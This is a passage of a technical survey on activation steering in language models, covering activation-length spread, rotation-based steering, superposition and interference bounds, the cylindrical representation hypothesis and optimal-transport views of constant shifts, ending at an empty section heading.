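*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that training adapts the size of each layer's update to the typical length of the stream at that layer, so the same update turns a longer stream less. For example, a perpendicular update of length 20 turns a stream of length 100 by about 11°, but a stream of length 141 by only 8°. Lengthening an activation therefore gives later layers less influence over its direction. The effect disappears at the end of the network, where a final normalisation removes the length before the model scores the vocabulary.

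### Do activations lie in a thin shell?

If all activations at a layer had nearly the same length, a fixed α would be nearly the same fraction of each length. For independent Gaussian coordinates, the √d result implies that the lengths have a relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 1/√(2d), or 1.1% at d = 4,096. Three studies have measured this spread in language models.

Nelson Guda's *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports the closest match to the theory. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured eight models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Aparin and Gaintseva used ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific papers.

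| Study | Tokens measured | Models | Relative spread of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guda | Last token of 40 short-answer prompts, averaged over layers | Seven, including two Gemma models | 2.3–3.6% |
| Dalili and colleagues | Last token of 5,918 question–answer pairs, fourth layer onwards | Eight, including Gemma-2-2B | 0.5–14.6%, depending on model and layer |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Last prompt token at 75% depth, averaged over ten text collections | Six Llama and Qwen models | 6.0–8.8% |
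| Aparin and Gaintseva | Same | Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% |

Guda's values are two to three times the baseline for independent coordinates. They fall with dimension as d^(−0.50 ± 0.18), and the theory predicts an exponent of −0.5. But the fit covers only instruction-tuned models run at one numerical precision, so it omits at least two of the seven models. The prompts are also unusually uniform. They call for one-word answers, and the published examples all end in "Final answer:", so their last token is the same.

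The same trend does not appear in Aparin and Gaintseva's more varied text. The theory predicts that Llama-3.1-70B, with four times as many dimensions as Llama-3.2-1B, should have half the spread, but they measured 8.8% for the larger model and 6.0% for the smaller one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread also varied with the type of text, from 5.2% on biomedical questions to 13.2% on news articles.

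Outlier dimensions could also make the spread of lengths narrow, even without concentration of measure, and at any value of d. Guda notes that these dimensions stay roughly constant across inputs. Suppose one coordinate always equals 100, and the rest of the activation has a length of 20, give or take 4. The rest varies by 20%, but the total length is 102, give or take 0.8, a spread of less than 1%.

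The Gemma results are hard to reconcile. Aparin and Gaintseva found spreads between 17% and 88% in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the text, and suggest that Gemma's additional normalisation of each block's output is the cause. But Guda found much smaller spreads of 3.6% and 2.7% in the 2B and 27B Gemma models, and Dalili and colleagues found 5–13% in later layers of Gemma-2-2B. The choice of text cannot fully explain the difference, since Gemma-2-9B also had a spread of 51% on TruthfulQA. Model size, layer or the way the researchers extracted the activations may contribute to it. Probes on Gemma-2-9B were also unusually weak in Aparin and Gaintseva's study, with 72% accuracy on sentiment in short film reviews, against 87–93% for the other six models.

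### Layers and token positions

Both the typical length and its spread change with depth. Vu and Nguyen describe lengths as growing exponentially across layers, so a coefficient tuned for a late layer can be far too large for an early one. Dalili and colleagues measured a spread of 7–13% in the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 2–8% in the others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the spread was smallest after the last block in all their models.

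Token position makes a much larger difference. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all tokens in a prompt, the spread in length at 75% depth rose to between 100% and 479%, depending on the model. In Llama and Qwen, the main cause is the first token, which draws attention from many heads and whose vector can be far longer than the others. If one vector in 100 were 50 times as long as each of the others, the spread would be 327%.

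Generated tokens are more relevant to steering, because most methods add their vector during generation. The lengths of these tokens' activations varied by 11–21% in the six instruction-tuned models, but by 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The spread in activation lengths affects how evenly a fixed α turns them. Suppose c = 0, the average length is 100 and α = 50. With a spread of 8%, activations one standard deviation below and above the average length end at cosines of 0.48 and 0.42 with the added vector, so they turn by almost the same amount. With Gemma's spread of 53%, the cosines are 0.73 and 0.31. A first token of length 5,000 would end at 0.01 and hardly turn.

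In most instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, activations at one layer lie roughly in a shell if we consider only the last prompt token or generated tokens. The shell is much thicker than it would be if the coordinates were independent. A shell is a poor description of the activations for all the tokens in a prompt.

### Steering by rotation

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, object that addition inevitably changes an activation's length, which they fear may degrade the generated text. They rotate the activation instead. In its simplest form, the rotation replaces h with

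r(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v).

This turns h towards s along the shortest path on the sphere until the cosine between them is γ. Spherical interpolation between image codes follows the same kind of path.

Rotation gives exactly the same direction as addition with a matched α, but the two differ in how much of the remaining content they keep. For r = 100, c = 0 and γ = 0.5, addition puts 58 along s and leaves the perpendicular part at 100. Rotation puts 50 along s and shrinks the perpendicular part to 87, because the length is fixed and any increase in the concept must reduce the rest of the activation.

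According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the published method also measures how close an activation is to each of two opposite poles, s and −s. It rotates the activation towards s only if the activation is sufficiently closer to −s, so it can leave unchanged an activation that already expresses the concept.

Vu and Nguyen's version uses one fixed plane for all activations. They compute a difference of means at many points in the network and choose the one most similar to the others as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the main principal component of all these differences, after removing its overlap with b₁. If p is the part of h that lies in this plane, steering to an angle θ gives

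h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂).

Researchers can also turn p by a fixed angle instead of setting its final angle. An adaptive variant acts only on activations with a positive component along b₁. All of these methods preserve the total length of h and the part of h outside the plane.

The method rotates only p, so the cosine with b₁ cannot exceed ‖p‖/r. If an activation has length 100 and its component in the plane has length 30, the highest possible cosine is 0.3. In 4,096 dimensions, the component in a random plane would typically have only about 2% of the activation's length, so the method depends on finding a plane in which activations have a substantial component. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation just after every normalisation layer, which changes each block's input without directly editing the residual stream.

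Using the same target cosine for every token can require large changes to tokens unrelated to the concept. Reaching 0.7 takes a turn of 44° from a cosine of 0 but only 8° from 0.6. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) therefore multiplies the target by the absolute value of the token's existing cosine with the direction. This protects unrelated tokens but makes the method less suitable for introducing an absent concept.

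Dalili and colleagues steer activations on a sphere. When they replaced spherical distances with ordinary ones, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 49.5% to 15.1%. The drop comes from the method's gate, which uses the same distances to weaken steering on prompts unlike the training data. With ordinary distances, the gate let far more steering through on the mathematics questions. Removing the gate while keeping the sphere reduced accuracy even further, to 0.6%. On truthfulness, the task for which they built the steering, the change of geometry reduced performance by only 2.1 percentage points. The large drop in mathematics accuracy therefore provides little evidence about whether activations should keep their length.

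### Six methods with the same direction

To separate the effects of angle and length, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six operations using the same concept direction.

| Method | New activation | Length | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αs, with one α for all tokens | Changes | Varies by token |
| Rescaled addition | The same, then rescaled to length r | Kept | Varies by token |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with α chosen for each token | Changes | γ |
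| Spherical steering | r(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v) | Kept | γ |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned towards s by the same angle for all tokens | Kept | Varies by token |
| Scaled spherical steering | β times the result of spherical steering | Multiplied by β | γ |

They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets were TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment in film reviews, and CivilComments for toxicity in online comments. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 pairs and used it to steer every token at one layer, 75% of the way through the model.

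The target cosines were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For methods whose final cosine varies by token, they searched for the strength that gave the target cosine on average. They measured success on each dataset's own task and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They also measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity.

### Concepts in the angle

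Before comparing the methods, they trained three linear probes for each model and dataset. One received the full activation h, another the unit vector h/‖h‖, and the third only the length ‖h‖. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their accuracies on SST-2 were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the first two probes' accuracies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the length-only probe scored between 45% and 58%.

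For Llama and Qwen, we would expect the first two probes to match, since dividing by vector lengths that vary by only 6–9% changes little. Gemma is a better test because its vector lengths vary so much. Normalisation made almost no difference there either, though the probes were weak. For all seven models, the length-only result shows that vectors for examples with and without the concept have similar lengths. The datasets cover only three concepts, each with two classes, so they do not show whether length reflects the intensity of a concept or the model's confidence in it.

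Intervention experiments also suggest that direction matters more than length. Guda isolated a component that covers more than 99% of the dimensions but excludes the directions most closely tied to the predicted token and to differences between prompts. At an early layer in ten models, halving this component changed the next-token distribution by an average of 0.047 nats. Shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which changes its direction but not its length, changed the distribution by 2.85 nats.

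Shuffling also moves the component almost three times as far as halving does, because it makes the component nearly perpendicular to the original. If the effect grew with the square of the distance, the larger move would account for a factor of eight, but the measured factor was 60.

In a more controlled test, Aparin and Gaintseva applied spherical steering and then turned the perpendicular part v, without changing the length or the cosine with s. Turning v by 0.2 radians (11°) raised perplexity by about 22%, or by 32–43% when they turned it towards a principal component of the activations. The direction of v therefore carries information that the model relies on, even when the concept reading is fixed.

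### When extra length helps

For each token, spherical steering and matched addition produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. The two methods performed similarly at low target cosines. At high target cosines, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy, with similar average success on the steering task.

Yet ordinary addition and rescaled addition, which also differ only in length, had similar perplexity at every strength, so extra length does not help every method equally. Fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity than rescaled addition at high strengths, although both keep the activation's length. This may be because the first token's activation is very long, so adding a fixed vector hardly turns it, while fixed-angle rotation turns it as much as any other token's. The comparison did not test this explanation.

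The scaled method isolates the effect of length by holding the direction fixed and multiplying the length by β. The table shows averages for the original length (β = 1.0) and for a 20% increase (β = 1.2).

| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.0 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1.0 (points) | Task gain, β = 1.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
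| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a target of 0.7, the longer activations had the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs. Shortening activations by 10% raised the average ratio to 262.5. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability, and that keeping the length exactly the same is not always best.

The results are consistent with this conclusion, but the benefit appears mainly where steering has already gone too far. A model is nearly as useless at 83.5 times its normal perplexity as at 151.8 times. At a cosine of 0.3, steering achieved most of the available task gain, and the extra length reduced perplexity by only about 1%. Llama-3.1-70B benefited somewhat more at that target, with perplexity falling from 1.96 to 1.78 times normal, but for most models, choosing a smaller angle would help far more than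 adjusting the length.

Length can also affect how well the concept works. At a target of 0.7, the 20% increase in length raised the task gain by 1.4 points, or 40% of the original gain, perhaps because less of the text was broken.

Scaling by β doesn't change the proportions within the activation, and normalisation gives the next block the same input for any β, so the benefit must come from the activation's size relative to the updates that later layers add. Aparin and Gaintseva instead suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. At a cosine of 0.7, rotation from c = 0 shrinks the perpendicular part to 71% of its original size, and β = 1.2 brings it back to 86%. Restoring it fully would take β = 1.4, whereas matched addition keeps it at full size automatically. The largest value tested was 1.2, so the best length for strong steering is unknown.

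## Overlap between concepts and side effects of steering

Adding a vector changes an activation's length and its angle to the target concept. It can also change how strongly the activation expresses other concepts, and the size of that side effect depends on how the concepts' vectors overlap.

### How steering one concept shifts the reading of another

Recall the storage model h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, in which feature i has strength zᵢ, representation vector aᵢ and probe vector bᵢ. If we scale each probe so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the reading of feature i is

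bᵢ·h = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The sum is the interference from other features in the text. Steering towards feature j adds αaⱼ to h. This raises feature j's reading by α and changes the reading of every other feature i by α(bᵢ·aⱼ). If bᵢ·aⱼ is 0.1 and α is 5, feature i's reading rises by 0.5, even though the text hasn't changed.

Steering along aⱼ doesn't change the other features' readings if aⱼ is perpendicular to their probe vectors. The representation vectors can still overlap heavily, as Garg and colleagues prove with a construction. In a slightly simplified version, we take two perpendicular unit vectors p and q, choose nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ in the remaining dimensions, and set aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Then, for i ≠ j, bᵢ·aⱼ = cᵢ·cⱼ, which is close to zero, although the representation vectors aᵢ and aⱼ have a cosine of about 0.9. Steering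 with the probe vector bⱼ instead would change the other readings almost as much as the reading of j, since adding αbⱼ raises the reading of j by 10α and every other reading by about 9α.

This arrangement needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues also show that if all the vectors have lengths near 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's probe and representation vectors nearly coincide, and different features are nearly perpendicular. In practice, longer probes have a drawback because they also magnify the part of an activation that no feature explains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for that part.

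Under this model, a difference of means equals Σ Δⱼaⱼ, where Δⱼ is the gap between the two classes in the average strength of feature j. This is a weighted sum of representation vectors, so it is the right kind of vector to add when steering. However, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that features that co-occur with the target can contaminate it.

Experiments fit this account fairly well. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at ten depths. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probes were. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched, so it may have come from correcting a mismatch between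 datasets.

### More features than dimensions

Some overlap is unavoidable in superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this. The researchers trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

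Rare features can share dimensions because they seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, the activation's dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. If all three are equally present, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish the activation from that of an empty input.

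Nobody knows how many features a language model stores. Researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 33.5 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, but autoencoders can split one feature into several, so that number is not a count of the model's features.

### How many features linear probes can read

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions it takes to store m features so that linear probes can read all of them. They required every reading to be within ε of the true value for any input with at most k features present, each with a strength between −1 and 1. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary, so the two bounds nearly match. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension, but the dimension needed grows roughly with the square of k.

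The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random unit vectors, each serving as its own probe. By the earlier bound on random cosines, two of them overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2), which becomes small once d exceeds about 4 ln(m)/μ². Setting μ = ε/k keeps the total interference from k features to at most ε and gives d ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε².

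The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of vectors, including constructions like the one with p and q. Its proof looks for an input on which some probe must fail:

- Put the products bᵢ·aⱼ in an m × m matrix. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the rank is at most d because the vectors have only d coordinates.
- By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
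- Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a graph must have, implies that so many pairs interfere that at least one probe responds this strongly to 2k other features.
- At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly these k features shifts the reading by more than ε, which breaks the requirement.

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU after each probe does not change how the lower bound grows. A decoder that estimates all the features together can work with fewer dimensions. Classical results in compressed sensing show that k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, if the decoder searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the activation. This decoder can identify which features are present and correct for their overlaps, whereas a fixed probe gives an overlap the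 same weight on every input.

Fixed probes also need far fewer dimensions if they only have to work on typical inputs. The k² arises because Garg and colleagues allow any set of k features, including the rare sets whose overlaps all push a reading the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a set chosen independently of the random vectors. The overlaps then have random signs and largely cancel, so k of them add up to roughly √k times a typical one. Without noise, all m readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

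d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

For a fixed error and failure rate, this grows as k log m. The guarantee depends on randomness that a trained network may lack, because the vectors it learns for features that often occur together can be far from independent.

### Interference at d = 4,096

Suppose a million features have random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, each vector serves as the probe for its own feature, and a text contains 50 of the features at strength 1. The overlap between two vectors is typically 1/64, or about 0.016. The interference in each reading is typically √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11, so readings are about 1 ± 0.11 for features that are present and 0 ± 0.11 for those that are absent. By chance, about three of the nearly one million absent features have readings above 0.5.

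Adversarially chosen inputs cause much larger errors. Together, the 50 features that overlap most with a given probe raise its reading by about 3.2, roughly three times the effect of the feature it is meant to detect. To keep every reading within 0.5 on all such inputs, the random construction above needs about 550,000 dimensions. Vompa's formula gives about 7,600 dimensions to meet that limit for a typical set of 50 features with 99% probability.

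A steering vector's largest chance overlap with any of the million features is about 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 among all pairs of features. Steering with strength α therefore shifts the most affected feature by about 0.08α, and α can be several times the strength of a natural feature. The activation in this example has a length of about √50 ≈ 7.1, so a steering vector half as long has α ≈ 3.5 and shifts that feature by about 0.28.

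A vector of length L produces a typical interference of L/√d in random directions, however many features it contains. Steering with α equal to the activation's length therefore adds as much interference as all 50 natural features together.

| Steering strength, as a share of the activation's length | Typical interference | Absent features reading above 0.5, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3 |
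| 0.5 | 0.12 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 21,500 |

Typical interference barely doubles over this range, but the number of false readings rises about 7,000-fold, because the bell curve of interference widens and the threshold of 0.5 is no longer so far out in its tail. A later normalisation layer does not help, because it shrinks the readings of present and absent features by the same factor, so just as many absent features still read more than half as strongly as a present one. A nonlinear layer can filter out weak readings, but a threshold suited to ordinary text would let many of these false readings through.

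Interference from steering is also more persistent than natural interference, which changes with the text. A fixed steering vector shifts the same features in the same direction at every token.

### Related concepts overlap more than random ones

Random vectors give a baseline for interference, but trained features are not random. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs when features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Structural interference can be much larger than incidental interference. If a related concept's probe has a dot product of 0.3 with the steering vector, steering at strength α = 3.5 shifts the probe's reading by about 1, as if the concept were fully present.

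Shi and colleagues describe a model of clinical recordings in which age and pathology were so entangled that researchers could not suppress one without affecting the other. Adding dimensions would not necessarily fix this, because age and pathology are also correlated in patients.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether geometry predicts side effects. In each of four language models, Duan added 300 autoencoder feature directions, one at a time, and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. To first order, later feature i changes by α times the dot product of the added direction with gᵢ, the gradient of that feature with respect to the activation. This gradient replaces the probe vector bᵢ and varies with the input.

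The best predictor of a feature's effects on other features was the number of similar directions around it in GPT-2 small, the direction's immediate effect on the output vocabulary in Pythia-70M, and the geometry of the autoencoder's encoder vectors in Gemma-2-2B. When Duan used all the predictors together to choose features in advance, the chosen ones disturbed fewer other features relative to their effect on the output in three of the four models. Overlap therefore has some predictive value, but no single measure of it works in every model.

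Overlap can also help steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the minimum steering strength each of many autoencoder features needed to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with one refusal feature also activates its neighbours, which promote refusal too. They had selected features that were active on safety-related prompts, so helpful neighbours were probably common. They did not measure effects on other behaviour, so a lower required strength may not mean fewer side effects.

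### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Steering vectors often work on one prompt and fail on another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (ICML 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts. They still assume that concepts are fixed directions, but no longer require independent concepts to be orthogonal.

Let r be the representation of a model's current output and r_c that of a fluent output expressing the target concept c. Under the hypothesis, the difference v_d = r_c − r is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts. The direction of v_d is the axis of a cylinder around this input. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts sum to zero, but this is true of any vectors that sum to v_d, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

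Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular parts with a two-dimensional normal plane. One of its directions comes from the target concept, and the other is the main direction of variation among the remaining concepts. A steering vector averaged over many examples rarely points exactly along a given input's axis, so part of it falls in this plane. That part reinforces the target concept in some sectors of the plane, but in others it favours competing concepts, and the target appears late or not at all. Since each input has its own axis and plane, the same vector can reinforce the target for one input and favour competing concepts for another.

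With fixed vectors and linear probes, adding αaⱼ changes feature i by α(bᵢ·aⱼ) on every input, so overlap alone cannot make side effects differ between inputs. The inputs must also differ in the feature's starting value or in how later layers respond. For example, suppose steering raises a competing feature by 0.2, and the next layer responds only when that feature exceeds 0.5. Steering then affects the next layer on a prompt where the feature starts at 0.4, but not on one where it starts at 0.

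### Tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B at two layers each, using 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, and later ran a check on Qwen2.5-14B. To look for the cylinder, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths for a single prompt and applied principal component analysis to them. They used the first component as the axis and the next two as the plane. These three components explained 95% of the variance, but much of that figure results from the method, because every optimisation started from a scaled copy of the same difference vector.

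They then measured how the loss, which is low when the model produces the target text, varied over the cylinder. It varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around the plane, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for a cylinder with random directions. The optimised directions therefore affect the loss more than random ones do, but the effect of the sector was a twelfth of the effect of moving along the axis. A better and a worse side can also arise without overlapping concepts, because any smooth loss that slopes across a plane is lower on one side of a small circle than on the other.

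In another experiment from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis. It then took a higher steering strength both to produce the target concept and to make the text incoherent. Gao presents this as a trade-off between activating the concept at low strength and keeping the text coherent. A simpler explanation is that removing the perpendicular part shortens the vector. If a vector of length 10 has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, removing the whole perpendicular part leaves a vector of length 5, and this shortening alone would raise the strength needed for both effects. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

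The researchers also argue that the length of the vector's whole perpendicular part predicts the size of the push in the normal plane. But in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, a random perpendicular vector has only about 3% of its length in any given plane, so the total length is a poor predictor of the push in the normal plane.

Finally, they compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. The similarity of two prompts' difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. This supports the claim that the axis alone does not determine the outcome for a prompt, but it does not show that hidden sectors determine it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, including prompts that need different strengths, concepts too complex for one constant shift, and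 a geometry that changes with context.

### Exact and approximate orthogonality

The case against orthogonality in the hypothesis is that a d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. For example, three concepts that vary independently can have perpendicular directions in three dimensions but not in two. This limit is correct, and it rules out a causal inner product that makes more than d concepts exactly orthogonal.

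But the example uses a case in which the overlap has to be large. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap of m unit vectors, which implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least

√((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This minimum overlap is 0.5 for three vectors in two dimensions and 0.0156 for a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which is almost the same as for random vectors. The limit also applies to the products bᵢ·aⱼ when every bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, so using separate probe vectors does not avoid it. Some interference is therefore unavoidable when there are more vectors than dimensions, but in high dimensions the unavoidable amount per pair is tiny. Interference becomes serious at high steering strengths, or when related concepts overlap by much more than the minimum. The 100 concepts in the experiments could all be perpendicular in any of the three models, so their number cannot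 explain why steering was unreliable.

The argument that sectors are unpredictable has a similar gap. Gao and colleagues point out that with more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. This is true if any number of concepts can contribute, but if only a few do, compressed sensing shows that the mixture can be unique and recoverable, provided the concept directions are known and suitably spread out. Two texts with 50 features each differ in at most 100 features, far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of a model's concept directions, so the sectors may still be unpredictable today, but because of missing knowledge rather than high-dimensional geometry. A more direct test of the hypothesis would measure the products bᵢ·aⱼ for the concepts being steered and check whether steering is less reliable when they are larger.

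## Distribution shape and the validity of a constant shift

Additive steering adds the same vector to every activation. This can map the distribution of activations without a concept onto the distribution with it only if the two distributions have the same shape. If the shapes differ, some activations need a different shift from others, even when the concept's vector is orthogonal to every other concept's vector.

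### Moving one class onto another

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. In steering, the starting distribution is the activations without the concept, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The target is the activations with the concept, with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁. Movement here means the average squared distance between an activation's old and new positions.

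If both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the optimal map is

T(h) = h + δ, where δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

This is additive steering with the full difference of means. If the covariances differ, the optimal map is affine, meaning that it combines a linear transformation with a shift:

T(h) = μ₁ + A(h − μ₀), where A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from these two formulas. The matrix A satisfies AΣ₀A = Σ₁, so the moved activations have the target's covariance as well as its mean. In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose the class without the concept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the class with it has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The optimal map sends −1 to 2 and +1 to 8. The constant shift sends them to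 4 and 6, so the moved activations have the target's mean but a third of its standard deviation.

A constant shift can be optimal even when the classes are not Gaussian. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that for any two distributions whose means differ by δ, the shift by δ is the smallest affine change that makes the means equal. Moving the mean by δ requires an average squared movement of at least ‖δ‖², and only a constant movement achieves this minimum. So if one class is an exact copy of the other displaced by δ, adding δ is the optimal map, even if both classes are skewed or split into clusters.

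A constant shift becomes inaccurate when the classes are skewed or clustered differently. Even an affine map cannot turn a symmetric class into a skewed one, because scaling and shifting leave skewness unchanged apart from its sign. In one dimension, the optimal map matches percentiles, so it moves an activation at the 90th percentile of one class to the 90th percentile of the other. The right steering strength therefore depends on where the activation starts along the line.

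The shift that adds a concept can differ in direction between clusters of activations. Suppose the examples cover two equally common topics, and the concept moves the activations for one topic by (3, 0) and those for the other by (0, 3). The difference of means is (1.5, 1.5). Adding it leaves each topic's centre 2.1 away from its target, compared with 3 before steering. If the concept moved the second topic's activations by (−3, 0) instead, the difference of means would be zero and steering with it would have no effect.

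A better match between distributions does not guarantee better steering. Optimal transport pairs activations by distance, regardless of their meaning. If 70% of the examples without the concept are about sport but only 30% of those with it are, a map that matches the two classes perfectly has to turn some activations about sport into activations about something else.

### The vector to read and the vector to add

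As in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the vector to add can differ from the best vector for reading the concept, even when a constant shift is exactly right. If both classes have covariance Σ, the separation between them along a direction w, in standard deviations, is

|w·δ| / √(wᵀΣw).

If Σ = diag(100, 1), an extreme case of uneven variance, and δ = (2, 2), the separation along δ is 8/√404 = 0.40. The direction with the largest separation is the linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ = (0.02, 2), which gives √4.04 = 2.01. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 58% of examples correctly along δ and 84% along the discriminant. The discriminant does better because it gives the noisy first coordinate little weight.

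The vector that moves one class onto the other is still (2, 2). Adding the discriminant (0.02, 2) leaves the mean 1.98 short in the first coordinate. That gap is only 0.2 standard deviations, so it would hardly affect a classifier's output, but half of the concept's displacement is missing. Whether this matters depends on how strongly later layers respond to the first coordinate.

Correlated coordinates make the difference more serious. Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and δ = (2, 1). The discriminant is then proportional to (1.1, −0.8), which subtracts the second coordinate to cancel the noise the two share. Adding this vector would lower the second coordinate, although the concept raises it. This account fits Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, in which the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were.

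### Matching the covariance as well

Singh and colleagues compared the constant shift with the affine map that also matches the covariance. In one experiment, they moved the activations of men's biographies onto those of women's and trained a new classifier to predict the person's profession. They measured the gender gap, the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises a profession correctly. In another experiment, they steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text.

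| Measure | No steering | Constant shift | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Completions classified as toxic, GPT-2 Large | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Perplexity of completions, GPT-2 Large | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

The affine map reduced the gender gap more than a constant shift did in all three models, and profession accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. It also removed most of the clustering by gender. Afterwards, about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label, as expected by chance. These results show that a constant shift leaves gender information in the covariance that a new classifier can use, but not that a language model uses this information when it generates text.

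The toxicity experiment tests generation directly. The affine map again had the larger effect, but it also raised perplexity more, so a stronger constant shift might have closed part of the gap at the same perplexity. In a third experiment, on bias between dialects of English, the two maps worked about equally well.

The affine map also needs much more data. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift has 4,096 numbers to estimate, while a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million. If a class has 4,096 or fewer examples, its estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula for A doesn't work without some correction. Singh and colleagues reduced the Llama activations to 768 dimensions before fitting their maps.

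### A separate shift for each cluster

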